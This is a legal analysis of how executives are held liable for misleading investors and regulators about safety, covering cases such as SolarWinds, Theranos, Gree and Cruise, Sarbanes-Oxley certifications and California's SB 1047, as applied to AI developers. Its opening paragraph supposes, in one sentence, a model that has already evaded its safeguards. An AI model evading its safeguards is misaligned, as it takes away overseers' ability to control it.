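Matrixx similarly warned in November 2003 that product liability claims could harm it, without mentioning that two people had already sued over Zicam. An AI developer would be doing the equivalent if it warned that a model "could" evade its safeguards when the company knew that one already had.

### Boeing and SolarWinds

The SEC's 2022 case against Boeing and Muilenburg is the clearest example of an executive being penalized for statements about physical safety. The SEC found that Muilenburg had edited and approved the press release Boeing issued after the first crash. In April 2019, he himself said that Boeing had confirmed it "followed exactly the steps" in its certification process.

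The SEC went further than negligence in its case against SolarWinds, whose software helps organizations manage their computer networks. In December 2020 the company disclosed that attackers had planted a vulnerability in its main product. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. Downes, Friedlander and colleagues (2024), in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, note that the agency had never before charged a chief information security officer individually over alleged cybersecurity violations. (Their law firm had filed a brief for business groups supporting SolarWinds on another part of the case.)

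A "Security Statement" on SolarWinds's website assured customers that the company restricted employees' access to its network and followed a password policy. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds gave out administrative access almost indiscriminately, and that a researcher had warned the company and Brown that the password to one server, "solarwinds123", was publicly available.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He found SolarWinds's blog posts, podcasts and press releases too general to mislead a reasonable investor. He also accepted the company's risk warnings, which described the possible harm "in stark and dire terms", and said that courts should judge disclosures on what the company knew at the time. But he let the fraud claim over the Security Statement proceed against both defendants. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but the judge held that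 false statements on a public website can mislead investors too.

Brown's warnings were part of the evidence against him. Downes and colleagues note that the judge remarked on the irony of the SEC accusing Brown of hiding risks from senior management while relying on evidence that he had repeatedly raised them. Security staff who see this may put fewer concerns in writing. However, the surviving claim was based on a public statement that Brown allegedly knew to be false, not on his having raised concerns.

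The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had settled in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On November 20, the SEC dropped the whole case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) imposed no penalty on either defendant. In its public notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC attributed the dismissal to "the exercise of its discretion" and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. The 2024 ruling can persuade other judges but does not bind them.

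### Theranos and Nikola

Theranos was a private company that claimed to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Its own analyzer could run only a few of them, and the company used other manufacturers' machines for most of its tests. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled with the SEC in 2018. She paid $500,000, gave up shares and voting control, and accepted a ten-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

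The criminal case had far heavier consequences. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors or conspiring to do so. It acquitted her on all four counts concerning patients and could not reach a verdict on three other investor counts. The judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld her convictions in February 2025.

To convict Holmes on the patient counts, prosecutors had to prove that she intended to cheat patients out of money, and she had dealt with investors much more directly. Her acquittal on those counts did not mean that the tests were reliable. A different jury later convicted her former deputy, Ramesh Balwani, who had overseen the laboratory, of defrauding both investors and patients. Fraud law can protect people who rely on a dangerous product, but prosecutors must connect the executive to the deception of those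 specific people.

Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric-truck company Nikola, exaggerated what his product could do. Nikola published a video of a truck that appeared to drive under its own power but was rolling down a hill. The company settled with the SEC for $125 million in 2021. A jury convicted Milton of securities fraud and wire fraud in October 2022, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. He remained free during his appeal, and President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, before he served any of the sentence. A pardon removes federal criminal punishment but does not cancel private claims.

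### Exaggerated claims about AI

US authorities have used the same laws against companies that overstated their use of AI, a practice often called "AI washing". In three cases, investigators could check such claims directly.

| Company | Claim | What the authorities alleged or found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | It used AI and clients' data to choose investments | It had not developed that capability | The company paid a $225,000 penalty in 2024 |
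| Presto, a restaurant technology company | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | The SEC issued an order in 2025 but no penalty |
| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed online purchases automatically | Contractors completed them by hand | Prosecutors and the SEC charged founder Albert Saniger with fraud in 2025 |

Only the Nate case targeted an individual. Prosecutors alleged that Saniger knew the app's automation rate was effectively zero. Private suits are also becoming more common. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from 7 in 2023.

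An investigator could test Presto's claim by counting the orders that needed a person. A claim about risk can't be checked this way, especially when the harm is rare. Suppose an executive says a system has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident each year, and the true chance is 10%. The system would still have a 59% chance (0.9^5) of going five years without an accident, so the executive's figure would probably look right for years. If there were an accident, the executive could say that unlikely events sometimes happen.

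It is easier to show that an executive misdescribed the evidence about a risk, as the SEC alleged in the Boeing case. Executives can make this harder to show by releasing less detail.

### Investors and victims

Critics object that investor law protects share prices rather than the people a product may injure. Boeing's SEC penalties went to investors, and Holmes was convicted of defrauding investors but not patients. A danger only to outsiders may not be material to a reasonable investor if it is unlikely to drive away customers or lead to lawsuits or new regulation. In a private claim, damages depend on how far the share price fell, not on how many people were hurt.

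A penalty can deter an executive no matter who receives the money. Serious dangers often matter to investors, because accidents lead to lawsuits, lost sales and grounded aircraft. Securities law can also cover statements written for other audiences, such as Boeing's assurance to passengers and SolarWinds' assurance to customers. In both cases the SEC could bring a claim without waiting for an injured person to sue.

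This reply is convincing where a company would pay heavily for the harm it hid. It is weakest for a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company is worth, because shareholders' losses are then a poor measure of what the public needed to know.

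## Signed certifications by executives

A certification is a signed personal statement that a report is accurate or that the controls behind it work. Signing one makes it harder for an executive accused of misleading investors to argue that someone else wrote the misleading statement, or that nobody passed on the facts that made it false. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, requires the leaders of listed companies to sign certifications. Now that SpaceX and Anthropic are listed, their chief executives and finance chiefs must sign them too.

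### Sections 302 and 906

The Act contains two overlapping requirements. Section 302 is in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, which covers commerce, and Section 906 is in Title 18, which covers crimes.

| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The chief executive and the finance chief, separately | The same two officers, who may sign jointly |
| What they certify | To their knowledge, the report contains no material misstatement or misleading omission and presents the finances fairly. They also certify the company's controls. | The report fully complies with the Exchange Act's reporting requirements and presents the finances fairly |
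| Fault | The statements about accuracy depend on what the officer knew | The officer must know that the report does not comply |
| Maximum penalty | None of its own, but the Exchange Act's general penalties apply | $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the officer acted "willfully" |

An honest mistake is therefore not a crime under Section 906. The statute doesn't define how a "willful" false certification differs from a knowing one. In criminal law, "willfully" usually means the person also knew the conduct was unlawful. A false Section 302 certificate can support a civil fraud claim by the SEC or investors. Willfully violating the Exchange Act is also a crime, with a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

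The SEC sets the wording of the Section 302 certificate and does not let officers alter it, even trivially. An officer with doubts must get the report corrected or refuse to sign. Refusing is not an offense under Section 906, which punishes only false certification. But a report without the certificate is incomplete, so the company would be breaking the law.

Neither section mentions safety, but Section 302 covers the whole report. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) concluded that Congress wanted senior officers to vouch for material non-financial information as well as the accounts. If an AI developer's annual report described the theft of a model as merely possible when the chief executive knew that a material theft had already happened, the certificate would probably be false too.

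The requirement applies only to annual and quarterly reports. Officers do not have to certify press releases, websites or the short reports that companies file after sudden events. Boeing's November 2018 assurance about the 737 MAX was in a press release, so Muilenburg did not have to certify it.

### Certifying the controls

Officers who certify a report vouch for its accuracy only as far as they know, so an executive who has arranged not to hear bad news could sign honestly. Section 302 therefore also requires officers to certify that they have designed controls to bring material information to their attention and have evaluated whether those controls work.

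The SEC distinguishes two kinds of control (Federal Register, 2003). *Internal control over financial reporting* keeps the accounts reliable, for example by requiring two signatures on a large check. *Disclosure controls* are broader procedures for collecting everything the company must report and getting it to senior management in time. A rule requiring staff to report failed safety tests to the people who draft the annual report would be a disclosure control.

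Companies face stricter requirements for their financial controls than for their disclosure controls. Management must keep documents that support its assessment of the financial controls, and asking staff whether the controls work is generally not enough. It cannot call the controls effective if it has found a material weakness. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also examine them. Officers evaluate disclosure controls every quarter, but no auditor has to attest to the parts that deal only with safety. The chief executive of an AI developer could therefore certify, without any outside check, that important test results reach management.

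The SEC can act over poor disclosure controls without alleging that the company misled anyone. In 2023 the video game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle charges, including that it failed to collect and assess employees' complaints of workplace misconduct. The SEC charged no executive. A similar SEC claim against SolarWinds failed in 2024 because the judge held that misclassifying two security incidents did not show that the company's system for reporting them was deficient. A single safety warning that never reached the chief executive would probably not show a deficient system either.

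### Sub-certifications

The chief executive of a large company cannot personally check every sentence of an annual report. Many companies therefore ask division heads and other managers to sign sub-certifications for the parts they know about. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require this. In an early guide, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2002) suggested that the chief executive and chief financial officer send a memo asking those who prepared the report to review it and explain how they verified their information. The two executives would then go through the report at a meeting with a disclosure committee and, where appropriate, the division heads.

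At an AI developer, the head of testing might have to confirm that every safety test described in the annual report was run on the released model. If two tests used an earlier version, she would sign and record that as an exception. The disclosure committee would investigate and decide whether to correct the report. If the chief executive saw the exception and certified the uncorrected report anyway, investigators would have a dated document showing what he knew. Lynn (2022), who writes on securities law, suggests that companies also plan for someone refusing to sign.

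Such a document matters because courts rarely treat the chief executive's own certificate as proof of scienter. *SOX 302 Certifications* (Zito, 2020; first published in 2007) reviews the early cases. In *Garfield v. NDC Health* (2006), a federal appeals court held that a certificate is evidence of scienter only if the signer had reason to know, or should have suspected, from glaring irregularities or other "red flags" that the accounts were materially wrong. Otherwise every accounting error at a listed company would support a fraud claim against the people who certified the accounts. A recorded exception could be such a red flag if the chief executive received it.

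Sub-certification can also leave nobody responsible. Suppose a company lawyer decides that the two tests on the earlier version are immaterial, and the committee tells the chief executive only that all the sub-certifications are in. The head of testing has disclosed the problem, the lawyer has made a defensible judgment, and the chief executive doesn't know there was an exception. The annual report may still mislead investors, but no one has knowingly signed anything false. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warns that with sub-certifications "the buck either stops somewhere else, or that no one knows where it stops". A lawyer quoted by Compliance Week similarly criticized chief executives who think a stack of sub-certifications is enough to let them sign.

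The wording of sub-certifications can reduce this problem. FindLaw recommends that, in some cases, companies ask managers to confirm specific facts or practices rather than general conclusions. *Is It Time to Take a Fresh Look at Disclosure Controls*, by the law firm BCLP, advises companies to tailor each sub-certification to the signer's job and keep the supporting documents. The chief executive would also have to see the managers' exceptions directly, since a summary can omit them.

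Sections 302 and 906 cover managers who sign sub-certifications only if they are also the chief executive or finance chief. In 2007 Zito could find no case in which the SEC had based a Section 302 violation on a false sub-certification. The SEC has since used sub-certifications to support other claims. WilmerHale's *SEC Charges SolarWinds and CISO with Fraud and Internal Controls Failures* (2023) reports that the SEC accused SolarWinds' security chief of signing a sub-certification every quarter that he knew, or should have known, was false. The SEC later dropped the case without proving the allegation.

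Sub-certifications offer little protection if the senior managers who sign them are committing fraud. The SEC accused several top executives at the hospital company Tenet Healthcare of hiding that its growth depended on a loophole in Medicare payments. All of them had signed sub-certifications. Tenet paid $10 million in 2007 without admitting or denying the allegations.

### The HealthSouth prosecutions

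HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had been inflating its earnings for years when Sarbanes-Oxley became law on July 30, 2002. Two weeks later its finance chief, Weston Smith, had to certify a quarterly report he knew was false. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Finance Chief Says Scrushy Intimidated*, Smith testified that he had planned to resign because the new law carried long prison terms. He said the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, changed his mind by describing plans to end the fraud.

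Smith signed the certification on August 14. The Los Angeles Times' *HealthSouth's Alleged Coverup Detailed* reports that the company then cut its earnings by $175 million and blamed Medicare rules. By this account, the certification requirement frightened Smith and may have ended the fraud sooner, but the executives tried to stop without admitting what they had done. Smith pleaded guilty in March 2003, the first of 15 HealthSouth executives to do so.

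Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. Prosecutors obtained an 85-count indictment in November 2003 and later reduced it to 58 counts, according to The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005). PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges* notes that five former finance chiefs testified against him. On June 28, 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts, including false certification.

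Scrushy's signature showed that he had vouched for the reports. To prove that he knew they were false, prosecutors relied heavily on former colleagues who had admitted taking part in the fraud, and the defense argued that those colleagues had deceived him. In a civil suit by shareholders, where the standard of proof was lower, an Alabama judge found in 2009 that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

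Prosecutors seldom charge executives with false certification, and when they do, they usually bring other charges too. Smith, for example, was also charged with conspiracy. Similarly, Zito found that in the Act's first five years, the SEC brought Section 302 claims only where there was also an underlying fraud or serious accounting irregularity.

One reason is that a prosecutor who can prove an executive knew a report was false can often also prove securities fraud, which carries up to 25 years in prison. The certification offense is most useful against an executive who signed knowing about a fraud but did not take part in it. After the Scrushy verdict, a lawyer told The New York Sun that prosecutors would probably learn to bring fewer charges and focus their cases (*Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*).

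### Whether certification changed reporting

In June 2002, a month before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. Researchers used this order to test whether investors valued the certifications. If certification gave investors new information, share prices should have risen when officers signed and fallen when they failed to.

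In a 2007 study of companies covered by the order, Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found no significant price reaction to either event. They suggested that investors could already tell which companies had reliable accounts. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked at the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that their shares did better than market movements would predict. Banks' assets are hard for outsiders to value, so investors may have learned more from an executive's assurance. AI developers resemble banks in this respect but differ in so many others that Hirtle's result is weak evidence about them.

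Share prices do not show whether executives reported more honestly. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies manipulated accounting estimates less after Sarbanes-Oxley but did more to improve their results through business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act also introduced new oversight of auditors and came just after the Enron scandal, so the study cannot show how much of either change was due to certification. AI executives who had to certify safety tests might similarly change which tests they ran rather than misreport the results.

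### California's SB 1047

California came close to requiring AI executives to certify safety under penalty of perjury. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to regulate developers of the largest models. Under the original text, a developer could avoid many of the bill's duties if it determined that it could reasonably rule out a model having a hazardous capability, such as making it significantly easier to build a weapon that could cause mass casualties. The developer had to certify the basis for that conclusion to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. Developers of other covered models had to certify each year that they were complying with the bill, also under penalty of perjury, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign.

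Critics including the startup investor Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse a model. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. He was right that a false statement is not perjury in California if the person making it honestly believes it. But the state's penal code treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a known lie. An executive who was unsure whether a model was dangerous would therefore have risked a perjury conviction by certifying, without qualification, that it was not, and perjury carries up to four years in prison in California.

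In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed the perjury provisions and left only civil penalties. Instead, a senior officer would sign an annual statement of compliance for the state's attorney general, describing how they had verified compliance and which materials they had reviewed. That description would have given investigators specific claims to check. The amendments also dropped the new agency and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" of safety.

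The legislature passed the amended bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. SB 53, the narrower law that California enacted in 2025, does not restore the perjury clause.

### Two possible certificates for an AI model

The wording of a certificate largely determines whether a prosecutor could ever prove it false. Suppose that a law made it a crime to sign a safety certificate knowing that it was false, and that a chief executive had to sign one of these two:

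- **Risk certificate:** "The model poses no unreasonable risk."
- **Test certificate:** "The listed tests were run on the released version and all results above threshold are reported."

To convict an executive of knowingly signing a false risk certificate, a prosecutor would have to prove what level of risk was unreasonable, that the model exceeded it when the executive signed, and that the executive knew this. Because there is no accepted standard for a safe model, expert witnesses could disagree about the first two points, even after a disaster. The prosecutor would probably need a private message in which the executive called the model too dangerous to release.

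The test certificate contains several factual claims, and the prosecutor would need to prove only one of them false. For example, the prosecutor could show that the developer never ran a listed test, ran it on a different version of the model, or left out a result above the threshold. Computer logs and result files could prove any of these. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the executive knew the claim was false, perhaps from an exception in a sub-certification. The certificate would also need to define terms such as "result". If a model exceeds the threshold in one run out of ten, the executive could argue that the "result" was the average of all ten.

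An executive could truthfully sign the test certificate while believing that the model was dangerous, because the developer might have omitted the most worrying test or set the threshold too high. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury under federal law even if the witness meant to mislead, and an executive might raise a similar defense. The test certificate is much easier to enforce, but a regulator would learn little about the danger from it if the developer could choose its own tests and thresholds.

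## Prosecution for lying to or hiding defects from regulators

Executives can go to prison for misleading a safety regulator even if they never signed a certificate and no investor lost money. US prosecutors can charge them under general laws against lying to a federal agency or obstructing its work. They can also use industry statutes that require companies, and sometimes individual executives, to report dangers without being asked.

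### False statements, fraud and obstruction

The broadest offense is in Section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within a federal agency's authority faces up to five years in prison. The speaker does not have to be under oath. A statement is material if it could have influenced the agency's decision, even if the agency did not believe it. The offense covers voluntary statements too, so an AI developer that chose to share test results with a federal agency could not lawfully falsify them. Section 1001 also forbids concealing a material fact, but courts generally require prosecutors to show that the person had a legal duty to disclose it.

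Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant schemed to obtain money or property by lying about something material, and used an electronic communication across state or national borders to do it. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a license is not "property" while it is still in the regulator's hands. Lying to get a product approved is therefore not wire fraud unless the scheme also aimed to take money or property from someone, such as the product's customers.

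Section 1505, one of the two obstruction offenses that matter most for safety misreporting, punishes anyone who corruptly obstructs a pending agency proceeding. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026), filed in the case of Uber's former security chief, accepts that prosecutors must also show a "nexus", or link, between the conduct and that proceeding. An executive who hid a defect before any agency had opened a proceeding would not have violated Section 1505.

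Section 1519 has no such limit. It punishes anyone who knowingly falsifies a record to impede or influence a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun, and carries up to 20 years in prison. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for this kind of falsification because the trial must take place where the defendant falsified the document, and prosecutors had held it in another state. The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* quotes Justice Elena Kagan as saying the offense is "relatively easy to prove".

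### Laws that require companies to report a danger

The general offenses rarely apply to an executive who simply stays quiet. Congress has closed that gap in some industries by requiring reports.

| | Nuclear power | Consumer products | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act and its rules, 10 CFR Part 21 | Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act | The federal vehicle safety law, which the TREAD Act strengthened in 2000 |
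| Trigger | Information reasonably indicating a defect or rule violation that could create a substantial safety hazard | Information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | The manufacturer determines that a vehicle or part has a safety defect |
| Deadline | "Immediately" under the Act. The rules normally allow 60 days to evaluate the problem, five working days to inform a director or responsible officer, and two days to notify the regulator. | "Immediately", which the regulator's rules define as 24 hours. A company may first investigate, normally for up to ten working days. | Five working days. Manufacturers must also submit regular data on deaths, injuries and complaints. |
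| Who must report | Individual directors and responsible officers of companies that build, own, operate or supply nuclear facilities | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers | The manufacturer |
| Penalty for individuals | A civil penalty for knowingly and consciously failing to report, and up to two years in prison for willfully breaking the rules | Up to five years in prison for a knowing and willful violation | Up to 15 years in prison for intentionally misleading the regulator about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone |

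The nuclear law is unusual because it places the duty to report directly on individuals. Suppose a supplier discovers that its valves crack under pressure. If engineers find that this creates a substantial hazard, the company must tell a director or an officer with authority over the work, who must then make sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission knows. The only exception is if the director or officer actually knows that someone else has adequately informed the Commission. Assuming that the power plant's owner has reported the fault is not enough.

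The duty to report dangerous consumer products falls first on companies, but the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* says it also applies to their directors, officers and agents. Until 2008, prosecutors could bring a criminal case only after the company had received a formal notice of violation, and the maximum sentence was one year.

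The vehicle deadline starts when the manufacturer "determines" that there is a defect, which gives a company a reason to keep studying the problem. Courts have limited this tactic by also starting the deadline when the manufacturer should have concluded that there was a defect. A person can avoid the 15-year penalty by correcting the report within a reasonable time, if they did not know that the violation would lead to a death or serious injury.

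In February 2014, General Motors reported a lethal fault in its ignition switches. Prosecutors said it had known of the danger since the spring of 2012. In 2015 they charged the company under Section 1001 and the wire fraud statute but deferred the case in return for $900 million, and they charged no individuals.

### Seven defendants and one acquittal

These cases all involve someone who allegedly hid a problem from a regulator, customers or both.

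| Person | What was hidden | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charley Loh and Simon Chu, chief executive and chief administrative officer of Gree USA | Dehumidifiers that could catch fire | Fire reports, test results, a lawyer's warning and internal emails | Jury convicted both in 2023; 40 and 38 months in prison |
| Amy Winslow, chief executive of Magellan Diagnostics | A fault that made lead tests read too low | A letter to customers that she had edited | Pleaded guilty in 2025; one year of home detention |
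| Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager in the United States | Software that cheated emissions tests | Emails and his meetings with regulators | Pleaded guilty in 2017; seven years in prison |
| Kevin Marsh, chief executive of SCANA | Delays to two nuclear reactors | An outside assessment and a colleague's cooperation | Pleaded guilty in 2021; two years in prison |
| Joseph Sullivan, security chief of Uber | A theft of personal data | A payment to the hackers and false statements to the regulator | Jury convicted him in 2022; three years' probation |
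| Mark Forkner, chief technical pilot of Boeing's 737 MAX | The wider speed range of the MCAS software | Messages to a colleague | Jury acquitted him in 2022 |

**Gree.** Loh and Chu were part owners of two California companies that imported dehumidifiers from the Chinese manufacturer Gree. The Justice Department's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) summarizes the trial evidence. Loh knew by July 2012 that some of the machines could overheat and catch fire, and warned that they needed a recall. The two men circulated the regulator's recall handbook and discussed the penalties they could face for withholding information. They met with Gree on September 19, confirmed the defects, and agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months.

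During those months, consumers and insurers reported more fires, an outside test report confirmed the hazard, and the executives' lawyer told them they must report it, but they kept selling the dehumidifiers. When they finally reported to the Consumer Product Safety Commission in March and April 2013, they left out the defects and claimed the machines were "safe for use as intended". The recall that September covered more than 2.2 million dehumidifiers.

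The jury convicted both men of conspiring to defraud the United States and of failing to report. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the delay had caused any particular fire. Courthouse News reports that the judge rejected both the government's request for sentences of up to ten years and the defense's request for probation. She fined Loh $12,000 and Chu $5,000. According to prosecutors, the two had received more than $6 million in bonuses for their work on the dehumidifiers, so the fines alone would have been a weak deterrent. Both men appealed (Cooley, 2025).

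The law had been in force for about half a century before anyone brought such a case. A second company, the air-conditioner seller Royal Sovereign, has since received a criminal fine for failing to report. A court ordered it to pay $8 million in April 2026, according to Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026). The Justice Department alleged that the company had known of at least 16 fires and continued selling.

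Magellan Diagnostics made devices that measure lead in blood. A malfunction produced falsely low results for thousands of children and other patients, who could have missed treatment. The Justice Department's *United States v. Amy Winslow, Hossein Maleknia, and Reba Daoust* lists the original 2023 charges, which included wire fraud and conspiracy to defraud an agency. Shortly before trial, Winslow pleaded guilty to a single count of selling misbranded devices with intent to mislead. Insurance Journal reports that this count concerned the letter Magellan sent to customers in 2014, after it had discovered the malfunction. The chief operating officer and the head of quality also pleaded guilty.

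Winslow was sentenced to one year of home detention and a $10,000 fine, while Loh got more than three years in prison for hiding a comparably serious danger. Loh went to trial on charges that covered his dealings with the regulator, whereas Winslow negotiated a plea to a narrower offense. An executive deciding whether to conceal a defect can't predict which outcome would follow.

**Volkswagen.** US prosecutors said that Schmidt wrote to a colleague that the company first had to decide whether to be honest, after researchers measured excess emissions from Volkswagen diesels on the road in 2014. He later met California regulators and gave them technical explanations that omitted the cheating software. James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, pleaded guilty, cooperated with prosecutors and was sentenced to 40 months in prison. In May 2025 a German court convicted four more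 former managers and engineers of fraud, subject to appeal, and sentenced two of them to prison.

The SCANA case concerned a construction schedule rather than a safety hazard. The South Carolina utility was building two reactors and needed to finish them by the end of 2020 to qualify for about $1.4 billion in tax credits. The engineering company Bechtel assessed the project and found that SCANA was unlikely to meet that date, but SCANA continued to reassure regulators and investors. Customers paid higher bills to fund the project until the company abandoned it in 2017. Stephen Byrne, deputy to chief executive Kevin Marsh, pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate. Marsh then pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. Because the lies had cost customers money, prosecutors did not have to argue that a regulator's approval was property.

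**Uber.** In 2016 hackers stole the names and driver's license numbers of nearly 600,000 people from Uber. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating a similar breach from 2014, and Sullivan was helping to lead Uber's response. According to the Justice Department, he said "we can't let this get out" and arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 in return for signing confidentiality agreements that described the theft as research. Sullivan then approved statements telling the FTC that Uber's stored private data was encrypted, although the new breach had shown that some of it wasn't.

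The jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction under Section 1505 and of misprision, which means concealing a known felony. The judge sentenced him to probation but warned that he would imprison the next defendant in a similar case. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's appeal, which left the conviction in place.

**Boeing.** Forkner told a colleague in a message that he had unknowingly lied to regulators, which looked like strong evidence. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud against airlines that had bought the 737 MAX, so they had to prove both that he deceived the FAA and that he schemed to take the airlines' money. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS, that his message was a complaint about a faulty simulator, and that Boeing and the government were using him as a scapegoat. The jury deliberated for less than two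 hours and acquitted him on all four counts.

### Cruise's incomplete crash report

The closest precedent for an AI developer is Cruise's report of its driverless-car crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human-driven car had thrown a pedestrian into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but it did not detect that she was underneath and dragged her as it tried to pull over.

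Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees gave the agency a summary on a video call the morning after the crash that left out the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical difficulties kept the crucial part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also omitted the dragging, although the report had to include "post-crash details". Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the written account in a second report ten days after the crash.

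In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*. In November prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. Cruise admitted responsibility, and prosecutors deferred the charge for three years in return for a $500,000 fine, cooperation, a safety compliance program and annual progress reports.

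Prosecutors charged no individual. They gave Cruise credit for ensuring that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the call with NHTSA. The firm blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgment, and did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. When so many people know a fact, it can be hard to prove that any one of them chose to leave it out of a report.

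The Cruise case shows that ordinary criminal law can apply to misreporting about an AI system. But it was unusually easy to prove that the company's report was incomplete, because the rules specified what it had to contain and a video showed what was missing. A developer of a general AI model, by contrast, might hide a worrying test result when no accident had happened and no agency had asked for a report.

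### What separates convictions from failures

The Gree prosecution succeeded because the executives had test results showing the defect, the law clearly required them to report it, and their messages showed that they knew both. When a test result is definite, a defendant can't easily recast a lie as a difference of opinion. Prosecutions are far more controversial when the dispute is over how to interpret data, as in the case of Scott Harkonen, a drug executive convicted over a press release about a clinical trial.

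Forkner's prosecutors had messages but no equivalent of the Gree test report, and there was a possible innocent explanation for what he had seen in the simulator. At Cruise, both the dragging and the duty to report it were clear, but the published record does not show who decided to leave it out. Sullivan had no general duty to tell the FTC about every breach, but corruptly hiding this one was a crime because an investigation was pending.

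The choice of charge also mattered. Wire fraud worked in the SCANA case, where the deception had cost customers money. It failed against Forkner, prosecutors dropped it against Sullivan before trial, and Winslow's plea did not include it. When an executive has a specific duty to report, prosecutors can focus on what the executive knew and failed to disclose, without having to show that anyone lost money.

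These cases are few, and prosecutors tend to bring those with strong documentary evidence, so concealment that left no written trace may never reach court. Executives could also respond to the Gree case by commissioning fewer tests or discussing the results only by phone. Reporting laws only partly counter this. The consumer-product regulator can treat a company as knowing what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed, but a criminal conviction still requires proof that the individual acted knowingly and willfully.

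For a frontier developer, safety evaluations could supply the test results and internal chat could show who had read them, but a law would still have to impose a duty to report.

### Whether prosecutors reach only middle managers

Critics say that prosecutors settle with the company, charge a few middle managers and leave its leaders alone, and there is good evidence for this. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied deferred prosecution and similar agreements between companies and federal prosecutors from 2001 to 2014. He found that prosecutors had charged individuals in only about a third of the cases, and that most of those charged were not senior officers.

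In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid. Juries later convicted two of the plant's engineering staff of misleading the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about earlier inspections, and both received probation. The operator paid $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, and no senior executive faced charges.

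Yet Loh, Winslow and Marsh were all chief executives. Loh and Winslow ran fairly small companies and handled the crucial information themselves. SCANA was much larger, but Marsh followed the reactors' progress closely because they were so important to the company. The chance of prosecution therefore seems to depend less on rank than on how many layers of staff separate an executive from the facts. This is bad for the public, because the largest companies usually have the most layers and can do the most harm.

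Prosecutors can also charge subordinates to help build cases against their superiors. Byrne's cooperation helped prosecutors secure Marsh's guilty plea. In the Volkswagen case, US prosecutors indicted former chief executive Martin Winterkorn in 2018, after Liang and Schmidt had pleaded guilty. Winterkorn denies wrongdoing, and Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial opened in September 2024 but stopped within weeks because of his health.

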